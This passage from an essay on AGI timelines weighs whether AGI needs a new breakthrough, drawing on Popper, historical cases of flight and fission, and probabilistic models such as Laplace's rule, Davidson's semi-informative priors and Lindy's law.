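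The 76% doesn't show that most researchers think AGI needs a breakthrough. Someone who expected present methods plus many small improvements to be enough could also have answered "unlikely", because that is more than scaling. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through intermediate steps before answering, were a new approach or more scaling. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, while the review was under way. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were mainly in academia, 19% in corporate research and about 20% students, so few of them would have known about the leading companies' unpublished work.

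### The case that present methods are enough

Many people at the leading laboratories, and the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, expect AGI to arrive without a long wait for a new idea. They have two separate reasons, which are easy to confuse.

One objection is that the abilities on the sceptics' lists may not need a breakthrough. Companies can train models on a much wider range of tasks, and the skills may carry over to tasks the models weren't trained on. Developers may also be able to work around a missing ability, as Daniel Kokotajlo suggests for learning on the job. A model can make up for being worse at learning than a person by being far faster and cheaper.

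The other reason is that AI systems may find the missing idea themselves, so AGI could need a discovery without people having to make it at a human pace. The AI Futures milestones follow this logic, with an automated coder first and a superhuman AI researcher after it. Sceptics object that this is circular, since a system that can't cope with novelty is unlikely to invent the method that would fix that. The reply is that the system might not need that kind of inventiveness. If a computer can test new training methods with little compute, a model that proposes thousands of variants may eventually hit on a good one. That depends on how well small experiments predict what works at full scale, and on how much of research consists of choosing the right question.

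History offers some support for the idea that discoveries need little computation. Sutskever points out that his team trained AlexNet on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64. He thinks the field now has more companies than ideas. If he's right, automated researchers would be most useful for producing ideas, which is also what sceptics most doubt they can do.

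Self-driving cars are a useful test of whether workarounds can replace a missing ability. Waymo has published data showing that its driverless taxis have fewer crashes than human drivers, even though the cars needed far more training than a teenager does. This suggests that poor data efficiency doesn't rule out automating a real job. But the company restricts its cars to mapped areas and employs people to help them remotely. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work until 2022, said in October 2025 that self-driving cars were nowhere near finished. Driving is also narrower than most professional work, so a workaround that succeeds there might not succeed in a law firm.

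### What the results of 2026 changed

The objection that language models had not produced any original discovery, which sceptics often raised in 2025, is now much weaker, at least in mathematics. If the Riemann hypothesis proof that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude holds up, a system built on current methods has helped to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so success there is weaker evidence of what AI can do in fields where nobody can check an answer for months.

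Sceptics also objected that reasoning models would not stay on course over long tasks, and that each increase in task length would require steeply more computation. METR's time horizons have continued to lengthen, and models have clearly gone further than these sceptics expected. But that doesn't settle whether the computation needed rises steeply, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

The claim that models can't keep learning on the job has held up better, since a model that proves a theorem still retains nothing from the work except its notes. The mathematical results also don't show that models now learn efficiently. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a high standard at the video game *StarCraft II* in 2019, but before it began practicing, it trained on 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. Current language models likewise train on far more text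 than anyone could read in a lifetime. Reliability in unfamiliar situations is harder to assess, but the lack of a large effect on employment so far suggests that it remains a problem.

Whether AGI needs a new idea therefore depends partly on the definition. An automated coder might well be within reach of present methods, since programmers can check much of its work automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires long-term memory, so there is more reason to think AGI in that sense needs a breakthrough, although the idea could already be in an obscure paper. There are many candidates for what might come after scaling. A task force of the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body, discussed the question with researchers in early 2025, and those discussions became *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025).

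### Popper on predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument that nobody can foresee a discovery. His target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws which allow people to predict its course, as Karl Marx predicted that capitalism would give way to socialism. In a preface he added to *The Poverty of Historicism* in 1957, Popper reduced the argument to five steps:

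1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can't be a theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails, because it aims at exactly such a theory.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (Richard McDonough, 2021) illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation by comparing population growth with available resources. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food.

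The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper thought this step almost self-evident, because if knowledge grows, people can't know today what they will only know tomorrow. *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of someone in 1957 with a clear idea of the internet and how it would work. Having that idea would have been closer to inventing the internet than to predicting it. The physicist David Deutsch similarly holds that predicting the content of new science amounts to creating it.

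Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If a research group could work out on Monday exactly what it will discover on Friday, it would already have made the discovery on Monday. If the calculation took until Friday, the group would not have predicted the result.

This argument is convincing about the full content of a discovery, but several kinds of prediction are still possible. A forecaster can know what an idea has to achieve without knowing how. Researchers can already say, for example, that they want a method that learns from a few examples and retains what it learns. Someone who has already made a discovery can also predict that others will make it. A company that has kept a new training method secret is in a better position than anyone to predict what its rivals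 will find.

Popper did not rule out all social prediction. As McDonough notes, he accepted that economists can predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. An article on the economic commentary website Mises Wire mentions a related defence of Marx, that he described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. AGI forecasters can make a similar defence, since few of them claim to have found a law of history. They mostly state probabilities, often on the condition that nobody deliberately slows development, and Popper's argument was not aimed at such forecasts.

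Popper's critique of Marx raises another difficulty for AGI forecasts, because publishing a forecast can affect whether it comes true. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak and change it, so publishing the theory helped to make its predictions fail. Similarly, a forecast that AGI is close may attract investment and bring it closer, or alarm governments and delay it.

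### Flight and nuclear energy

Popper's argument concerns what people will discover. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the history of technology to argue that the date is equally unknowable. He argued that experts who don't see how to do something will say it is fifty years away, whether it is really fifty years away or two. A good forecast depends on what the people closest to success know, which is hard for anyone else to judge. The original records of his examples are less clear-cut than the usual retellings.

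In a 1908 speech to a French flying club, Wilbur Wright said he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, and Wilbur said the experience had made him distrust his own predictions. He was telling a story against himself seven years later, and in testimony for a subsequent patent case he remembered the prediction as "not within our lifetime". He had good reason to be discouraged in 1901, because the brothers' glider that year had produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested model wings to get better figures. Their 1902 glider flew well, which made his forecast out of date within about a year.

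On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day. He soon realised, by his own account, that if a neutron could break up an atom and release two more neutrons, the reaction would sustain itself.

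The report in *The Times* shows Rutherford discussing a particular technique, the bombardment of atoms with protons, and he was right that it wasted energy. His forecast did not fail overnight, as people often say. Szilard understood the chain reaction better than anyone, but he had no material that would make his mechanism work, and he spent years looking for a suitable element. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent in secret, to say that there no longer seemed to be any point in maintaining it. A few days earlier, chemists in Berlin had found the first evidence that neutrons split uranium, which was the fact he had been missing.

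Yudkowsky's third example is Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining reaction in uranium was impossible. This comes from Szilard's recollections, in which Fermi calls a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asks what that means, answers ten per cent. The open question was whether a splitting uranium atom releases enough neutrons. Experiments in New York and Paris, some of them Fermi's own, gave encouraging answers by that spring. His reactor first ran on 2 December 1942, nearly four years after the conversation. (Yudkowsky also recalls Fermi later saying that fission power was fifty years off, but admits that he didn't keep the reference.)

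A 10% forecast can be sound even if the event happens. If Fermi had made ten such forecasts and one had come true, he would have been perfectly calibrated. The Wright and Szilard episodes are better evidence that people at the front of a field can think success is far away when it's close. They also show that the uncertainty can shrink quickly. Once physicists knew that fission released neutrons, the main remaining question was how much pure uranium and graphite a reactor would need, which they could estimate, so the date was much easier to predict in November 1940 than in November 1938.

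### Technologies that came late

Yudkowsky chose his cases because the experts in them were memorably wrong, but in other cases experts expected an advance too soon. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies power to a grid. Examples in AI include Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast in 1965 and Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

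Fusion is an imperfect counterexample because physicists already understood the basic reaction in the 1930s. The long delay since then has come mainly from the difficulty of containing an extremely hot gas and getting more energy out than goes in. Fusion therefore shows how long a technology can take after the central discovery, but provides little evidence about how long the discovery itself takes. Still, it refutes a careless reading of the flight and fission cases, which treats an expert's "fifty years" as a sign that success is near. Yudkowsky himself rejects that reading, pointing out that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was.

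Experts have made large errors in both directions, but a few anecdotes from each side can't show whether their predictions are more often too early or too late.

### Timing an idea without knowing its content

Forecasters can often estimate when an idea will arrive without knowing what it is, contrary to the argument's premise. Nobody in 2012 could have listed the algorithmic improvements of the following decade, since that would have meant inventing them. But someone who knew the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI later measured could have made a useful forecast of future efficiency without knowing anything about the next improvement.

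This works because the rate averages over a large number of ideas. If AGI depends on one particular idea, forecasters have no such average and must instead ask how long similar discoveries took. Their answer then depends on which discoveries they include. Deutsch objects to extending any trend without an explanation of what causes it. In AI, forecasters who extend the rapid improvement in benchmark scores will expect AGI soon, while those who extend the slow progress in continual learning will expect it in centuries. Without a theory of how scores relate to the missing abilities, they can't tell from the data which trend to extend.

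Simultaneous discovery is another reason to think that the timing of discoveries isn't pure chance. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking, someone will make the discovery. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, claiming that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries appear to have only one author because rivals drop their work when they hear that someone else has finished.

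On this view, a forecaster could track the conditions for a discovery without knowing what it will be. Groups in New York and Paris, for example, found the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other, because after the Berlin result they all knew where to look. In AI, the comparable conditions would be cheaper computation, better software and many more researchers.

Multiple discoveries would also occur if luck played a large part, however. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 ripe apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. Some apples attract several hands and others none. The number of hands per apple follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1, so the chance that exactly *k* people reach for the same apple is

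*P*(*k*) = *e*⁻¹ / *k*!

which gives about 184 apples with two hands, 61 with three, and so on. The table compares these figures with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had studied.

| Independent discoverers | Merton and Barber's cases | Expected from Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

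For discoveries with two, three or four discoverers, chance fits the data nearly as well as inevitability does. The same model leaves about 368 apples untouched, which correspond to discoveries that were ready to be made but that everyone missed. Only the last row suggests that some discoveries attract far more people than chance would predict, and famous disputes over priority may have made those cases easier to find. All the apples in Price's model are also ripe from the start, so it can't show how much conditions matter in making a discovery possible.

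The record of simultaneous discovery therefore suggests that the right conditions can make an idea possible and more likely to be found, but it may still go unfound for years. Historians can see that a petrol engine light enough for powered flight was available by 1903, but someone forecasting AGI doesn't know whether the equivalent of that engine already exists.

### Why an unforeseeable discovery need not be far away

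Some sceptics argue that AGI is distant because it depends on an idea nobody has had yet. One version of the argument puts the chance of AGI by 2032 below 0.1%, partly because nobody knows which approach will replace large language models or how long it will take to find. But that uncertainty also means nobody can rule out finding it within a few years. A probability that low needs positive evidence that the idea is far off, such as a list of the steps that must come first and a reason why each is slow. Anyone who could supply that evidence would already have to know a good deal about the idea.

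Yudkowsky tested this kind of confidence at a conference where well-known researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far away. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident could not happen within two years. After a silence, one person named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, when the best systems were scoring 50 to 60%. Systems passed 90% in 2019, so the second forecast seems to have been right, though not by a wide margin. The answers suggest that researchers can make sensible predictions about specific tasks over two years, but they offer little support for confident predictions about all possible methods over several decades.

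Experts may also misjudge how far away AGI is because they judge its difficulty by working with today's tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a single graduate student today to do in a week everything the whole research community could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. The poll was informal, but the effect is real enough that a researcher's sense of how hard AGI would be now is a poor guide to how hard it will be in 2035. However, better tools speed up work on problems that researchers already know how to approach, and they may help less with a problem that nobody understands.

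The opposite conclusion, that AGI is probably close because experts have missed other breakthroughs, has the same flaw. The discovery could come next month, or AGI could need four discoveries, each of which makes the next one foreseeable.

A forecaster can allow for all this by giving separate probabilities to the cases where AGI does and doesn't need a new idea. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that present methods are enough and, if they are, a 60% chance of AGI by 2035. If AGI needs a new idea, she gives it a 20% chance by then. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20% = 36%. If the corresponding figures for 2060 are 95% and 55%, her overall probability rises to 71%, leaving a 29% chance that AGI comes later or never. These numbers are only illustrative, but the argument can justify a spread of this kind. Even if she became certain that AGI needs a new idea, her probability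 for 2035 would fall only to 20%, and she would need to know something about when the idea will arrive to push it below 1%.

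## Breakthroughs modelled as random arrivals

A forecaster needs some basis for saying that, if AGI requires a new idea, it has a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. One option is to treat breakthroughs like earthquakes, which nobody can predict individually but which happen at some average rate. The mathematics is short, and it shows how much a date depends on assumptions that forecasters often leave unstated. The rates in the examples below are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

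### One missing idea

Suppose AGI needs exactly one more idea, and the hazard rate for finding it is 1 in 20 per year. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Call it λ, and divide the future into very short periods of length *d*. The chance of finding the idea in any one period is λ*d*, so the chance of getting through *t* years without it is (1 − λ*d*) multiplied by itself *t*/*d* times. As the periods get shorter, this product approaches

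*P*(*T* > *t*) = exp(−λ*t*),

where *T* is the wait and exp(*x*) means the number *e* raised to the power *x*. Statisticians call this an exponential distribution. Its mean is 1/λ, or 20 years in the example, and its median is ln 2/λ, or 13.9 years. There is a 5% chance that the wait lasts less than about a year and a 5% chance that it lasts more than 60. Even someone who knew the exact rate could not narrow the date down any further.

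The exponential distribution is also memoryless, so the time already spent waiting makes no difference to the time left. The chance of finding the idea in the next ten years is 39%, and if nobody has found it by 2056, the chance for the ten years after that is still 39%. A forecaster who believed in this model would give a median of about 2040 in 2026 and about 2050 in 2036. When the hazard rate is known and constant, a correct prediction stays the same distance away, although people often make fun of predictions that do this.

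### Several missing ideas

Now suppose AGI needs twenty ideas that researchers can find only in order, at an average of one a year. The mean wait is still 20 years, but the 5th to 95th percentile range narrows to between 13 and 28 years, because delays on some ideas are partly offset by time saved on others.

The wait for *k* ideas in sequence follows a gamma distribution. AGI has not arrived by time *t* if fewer than *k* ideas have arrived, and the number of arrivals follows a Poisson distribution, like the hands in Price's model of the apple tree. Adding up the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* − 1 arrivals gives

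*P*(*T* > *t*) = Σ exp(−λ*t*) (λ*t*)ʲ / *j*!, for *j* = 0 to *k* − 1.

The table keeps the mean wait at 20 years and changes only the number of ideas.

| Ideas needed | Average wait for each | Median | 5 to 95% range | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 13.9 years | 1 to 60 years | 39% |
| 2 | 10 years | 16.8 years | 4 to 47 years | 26% |
| 5 | 4 years | 18.7 years | 8 to 37 years | 11% |
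| 20 | 1 year | 19.7 years | 13 to 28 years | 0.3% |

The number of missing ideas therefore matters as much as the rate at which they arrive. Two researchers could both expect AGI to take about 20 years on average, one because she thinks the field lacks a single deep insight and the other because he thinks it has twenty ordinary problems left to solve. She should give AGI within ten years more than a hundred times the probability he does, and she should also think it far more likely than he does that AGI takes more than forty years.

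The chance of AGI also depends on how many missing ideas it needs and whether researchers must find them in order. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Richard Sutton each favour a different candidate for what is missing. Suppose each candidate has a hazard rate of 1 in 20 a year, which gives it a 39% chance of arriving within ten years. If any one would be enough, the rates add up to 3 in 20, and the chance of AGI within ten years is 78%. If AGI needs all three and researchers pursue them at the same time, the chance is 0.39 × 0.39 × 0.39, or 6%. If researchers must finish each one before starting the next, it is 1.4%.

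These figures hold only if the three discoveries are independent, which is doubtful. Cheaper computers would probably speed up all of them, and a flaw in how the whole field thinks about learning could hold them all back. If the three discoveries always arrived at the same time, the chances of getting at least one and of getting all three would both be 39%. Dependence of this kind therefore makes AGI less likely to come soon if any one of the discoveries would be enough, and more likely if all three are needed.

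### When nobody knows the rate

In practice nobody knows the hazard rate, so a long wait is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 5 or 1 in 100 a year. Her chance for the coming year starts at about 10%. If twenty years pass without the idea, the faster rate becomes unlikely, because it gave only a 2% chance of such a long wait. She now gives the slower rate a 98% probability, and her chance for the coming year has fallen to 1.4%. Toby Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that in cases like this only the observer's knowledge has changed, not the event itself.

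The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an answer for someone who has no idea what the rate is. His rule of succession concerns repeated trials that each have the same unknown chance of success, and treats every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. A billiard table gives a simple derivation. Roll one ball and mark where it stops, then count each later ball as a success if it stops to the left of the mark. The unknown chance of success is the position of the mark. If *n* balls have all stopped to the right, the next one succeeds only by stopping further left than every ball so far. Each of the *n* + 2 balls is equally likely to be the furthest left, so the chance is

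1/(*n* + 2).

Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He put the start of history 5,000 years earlier and, as the philosopher John Norton recounts, calculated odds of about 1.8 million to one in favour of the sun rising the next day.

For AGI, each year of research could count as a trial, starting in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Seventy years have passed without success, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/72. The chance of ten more failures is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. That leaves a 12.3% chance of AGI within ten years.

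The rule's obvious defect here is that it ignores what people usually know from the start about how hard or rare something is. Before any trials, the formula gives 1/2, so in 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, by Tom Davidson, gives a similar example about nuclear war. Counting from 1949, when a second country got nuclear weapons, the rule would have put the chance of a nuclear war in 1950 at 50%.

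The answer also depends on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another decade without earthquakes, while the other counts it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 50%, and the paper recommends using this limit. After *a* years without an event, the chance of another *t* years without one is then *a*/(*a* + *t*).

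### Davidson's forecast of 2021

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, replaced Laplace's 50% with a more realistic estimate. Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI's arrival if they had been isolated since 1956 and told each year only how much effort was going into AI and whether AGI existed yet. He defined AGI as a program, or set of programs, that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

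His model needs four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first attempt;
- the date from which to count failures;
- the definition of a trial;
- the number of "virtual successes", which sets how quickly failures lower the estimate.

With one virtual success, Davidson's usual choice, a first-trial probability of 1/*N* falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is

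*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

The table applies this formula to the 70 years since 1956 and the ten years from 2026.

| First-trial probability | Chance per year after 70 failures | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |

The first-trial probability matters more than anything else in the table, and Davidson had only weak evidence for it. He used four reference classes, which are sets of past cases that might resemble AGI.

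| Reference class | Suggested first-trial probability | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
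| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Under the cautious reading in the first row, a serious field has a 25% chance of achieving a central aim within a century. Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological successes with a median completion time of 75 years, but the list left out fields that failed, so he lowered the probability it implied. He settled on 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single estimate.

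Counting each calendar year as one trial doesn't account for how much research is done that year, so he also tried two other definitions. In the first, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI to date. He assumed growth of 4.3% a year for a typical research field and 11% for AI, which gives AI about two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field. In the second, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop a single AI system, so a year in which that record doubles counts as about 70 trials.

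Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher effort and 15% with computation. After combining the three and giving a 10% weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1% to 18% by 2036. These figures date from 2021 and are based on the failure to build AGI up to 2020. He calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, the 8% would fall to 4.6%.

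Laplace's rule leaves no room for the possibility that AGI can't be built, because it gives endless failure a probability of zero however many failures there have been. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) describes this consequence as apparently counterintuitive. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* similarly argues that Laplace's sunrise bet should perhaps have given extra weight to the simple hypotheses that the sun always rises or never does. Davidson found that allowing for impossibility made only a modest difference. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, a 20% initial weight on "impossible" rose to only 23% by 2020, and it lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%.

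Davidson's model also undermines a common argument that AGI must be far off because people have been failing to build it since the 1950s. At 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/370, because someone who expected the work to take centuries would not be surprised by seventy years without success. Failure is strong evidence only against people who expected AGI quickly. *The early predictions by Simon and Minsky deserved a large correction, but a forecaster who was already doubtful in 1956 has little reason to be much more doubtful now.*

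Davidson's basic model gives AGI its highest annual chance in the first year. A natural objection is that AGI surely needs several steps, so its chance must have been far lower in 1957 than in 2020. Davidson simulated a version with ten steps in sequence, set so that both versions gave the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years. Its annual chance began near zero and overtook the basic model's after about 50 years. By 2020 the two annual chances were within a factor of two of each other, because the simulation used only the fact that at least one step remained. A forecaster who knew that nine of the ten steps still lay ahead would give a much lower estimate.

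A bigger weakness is that the model leaves out what AI systems can do. Davidson excluded this deliberately, and thought that doing so made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. By 2026, the excluded evidence includes the test results and mathematical proofs that have led other forecasters to move their dates earlier. Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point to adjust for such evidence, not as an alternative to forecasts that already use it.

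### Lindy's law and the next transformer

The formula *a*/(*a* + *t*), which Sevilla and Erdil derived by shrinking the trials in Laplace's rule of succession, is known as a form of Lindy's law. In this version, something that has lasted *a* years has an even chance of lasting another *a* years. The name comes from an anecdote about regulars at Lindy's delicatessen guessing how long comedians' careers would last.

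Ord derives it from an unknown hazard rate. Suppose the rate *k* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum *K*. Averaging exp(−*kt*) over all those rates gives a chance of

(1 − exp(−*Kt*)) / *Kt*

that the wait exceeds *t*, and for long waits this is close to 1/*Kt*. For a wait that has already lasted *a* years, the chance of lasting *t* more is the chance of exceeding *a* + *t* divided by the chance of exceeding *a*. The maximum rate *K* cancels, which leaves

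*P*(wait exceeds *t* more years) = *a* / (*a* + *t*).

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same result with a different argument. If we observe something at a random moment in its life, there is an even chance that it is still in the first half and will last at least as long again. Gott tested the idea on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% intervals. But this is only weak support for the method, because the intervals are so wide. For something nine years old, the interval for the remaining time runs from three months to 351 years.

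In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander applied Lindy's law to AI to answer people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected to wait about nine more years for an equally important idea, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, which he dated to 2010, he gave a median wait of sixteen years and a 25% chance of one within five.

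Alexander's arithmetic is right. Setting *a*/(*a* + *t*) to 50% gives *t* = *a*, and setting it to 75% gives *t* = *a*/3, which is 3 years for the transformer and 5.3 for deep learning. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for the next breakthrough comparable to the transformer, and a 5% chance of waiting more than 171. His conclusion depends only on the early part of the distribution, and that part does count against anyone who is sure that a new paradigm is decades away.

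But the result depends heavily on which past ideas count as comparable. Alexander's list of landmarks includes multi-layer networks in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, the training of chatbots on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning models in 2024. Sevilla and Erdil show how to use several past events at once, with three large earthquakes in Chile as their example. They multiply the probabilities of the gaps between the earthquakes and of the quiet period since the last one, then average over all possible rates. If there have been *b* events in the *T* years since the first of them, the chance of none in the next *t* years is (*T*/(*T* + *t*)) raised to the power *b* − 1. This chance varies widely depending on which of Alexander's landmarks count.

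| Ideas that count as comparable | Median wait from 2026 | 25% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer alone (Alexander's calculation) | 9 years | 3 years |
| 1967, 2010 and 2017 | 24 years | 9 years |
| All five since 1967 | 11 years | 4 years |
| The four since 2010 | 4 years | 1.6 years |

The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The last row counts smaller advances, so anyone who thinks AGI needs an idea on the scale of deep learning will reject it. The second row will be rejected by anyone who thinks the long gap before 2010 is no guide to today's much larger field.

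A new idea could also be as important as the transformer without being the one that AGI needs. If only one in three such ideas were the right one, researchers would have to find three on average. Lindy's law doesn't help estimate that fraction.

Ord also warns, more generally, that the formula suits a forecaster who knows nothing except how long the wait has lasted, and that any further knowledge should change the estimate. A forecaster using Lindy's law would expect a 90-year-old to live another 90 years. Over a person's whole life, such guesses are too high exactly as often as they are too low, so they are well calibrated in one sense, but nearly all of them are inaccurate.

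### More researchers and harder ideas

Alexander thinks forecasts from Lindy's law are too slow because the number of AI researchers is growing so fast. A reader of *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* made a similar objection to Laplace's rule, arguing that better technology should make AGI more likely every year. A model can represent this increase with a rising hazard rate.

Let the rate start at 1 in 20 and grow continuously at *g* per year, so that after *t* years it is λ exp(*gt*). The chance of still waiting depends on the total hazard so far, which is the area under the curve of the rate:

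*P*(*T* > *t*) = exp(−(λ/*g*)(exp(*gt*) − 1)).

Setting this to 50% gives a median of ln(1 + *g* ln 2/λ)/*g*. With *g* at 20%, the median falls from 13.9 to 6.6 years. (If the rate instead multiplies by exactly 1.2 each year, the median is 6.9.) The effect on long waits is much larger, because the rate keeps rising until the idea is found.

| Growth of the hazard rate per year | Median | 95% chance within |
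|---|---|---|
| +20% | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| +5% | 10.5 years | 28 years |
| None | 13.9 years | 60 years |
| −5% | 23.6 years | Never reaches 95% |

In the last row, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the field does. The total hazard then never exceeds 1, which leaves a 37% chance that nobody ever finds the idea. A difference of a few percentage points in growth can therefore determine whether a discovery is nearly certain within a working lifetime or may never happen.

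Alexander says that fields normally gain researchers as the easy discoveries run out, and that these effects roughly cancel, so the time between advances stays about the same. He expects advances in AI to come faster than this pattern would predict, because the field's workforce has grown at a pace unprecedented for a science and because AI systems will increasingly help with the research.

Davidson's study gives a reason for caution about the 20% row. Davidson prefers to assume that each 1% increase in the total research effort so far has the same chance of producing AGI. A field that grows at a steady 11% a year has the same number of these increases every year, so its hazard rate stays constant even though its workforce grows exponentially. The hazard rate would grow as fast as the workforce if each year of a researcher's work had the same chance of success, but Davidson rejects that assumption.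 Across the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while the pace of technological progress stayed roughly constant, which suggests that each additional researcher achieved less. For the hazard rate to rise, growth would have to speed up, or computers would have to take over work that people now do.

The number of AI researchers also can't grow by 11% a year indefinitely, as Davidson notes. If the rate in the first row stopped growing after five years, the median would increase only from 6.6 to 6.9 years, but the time to reach a 95% chance would increase from 13 to 24 years. The median changes little because half of the probability falls within the first few years of growth.

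### How long mathematical problems stay open

Data on real discoveries could show whether a constant hazard rate is at all realistic. The most relevant attempt for unsolved problems is *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, for which AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and settled, and updated the list in 2020. AI Impacts included the unsolved conjectures in its calculation because leaving them out would make problems look easier than they are.

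The share of conjectures still open falls exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. This corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year, or 1 in 170, which is the source of Davidson's figure for conjectures. It's a little surprising that a constant rate fits so well, because easy conjectures should be resolved first, which would lower the rate over time. The growing number of mathematicians may have offset this, or the data may be too sparse to show either effect.

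Bergal, the page's corresponding author, lists several possible biases in the sample. People may remember an old conjecture better if someone eventually solved it, which would make the waits look too short. They may also remember conjectures because they were exceptionally hard, which would make the waits look too long. The sample also differs from AGI because every conjecture began as a precise statement that mathematicians could try to prove, whereas nobody has stated the missing idea in AI as a question with a definite answer.

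The rate has probably changed since 2020. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that AI has been solving problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten further mathematical advances by its model Astra, then unreleased, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. Many mathematicians see this as an abrupt change in what AI can do. If they are right, the half-life AI Impacts estimated from centuries of human work is already too long for at least some kinds of problem. A forecaster in 2020 would have seen no sign of this in the curve, because it fitted a constant rate well.

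### Whether the randomness is real

A sceptic could object that calling breakthroughs random only describes our ignorance. Physicists can measure the rate of radioactive decay by counting decays in many atoms. But AGI will have only one arrival date, which depends on what particular people know and try, so nobody can measure a rate by counting arrivals. Someone at a company with a promising secret method could reasonably put the chance of success next year at 50% while an outsider puts it at 3%, and no experiment would show which of them had the true rate.

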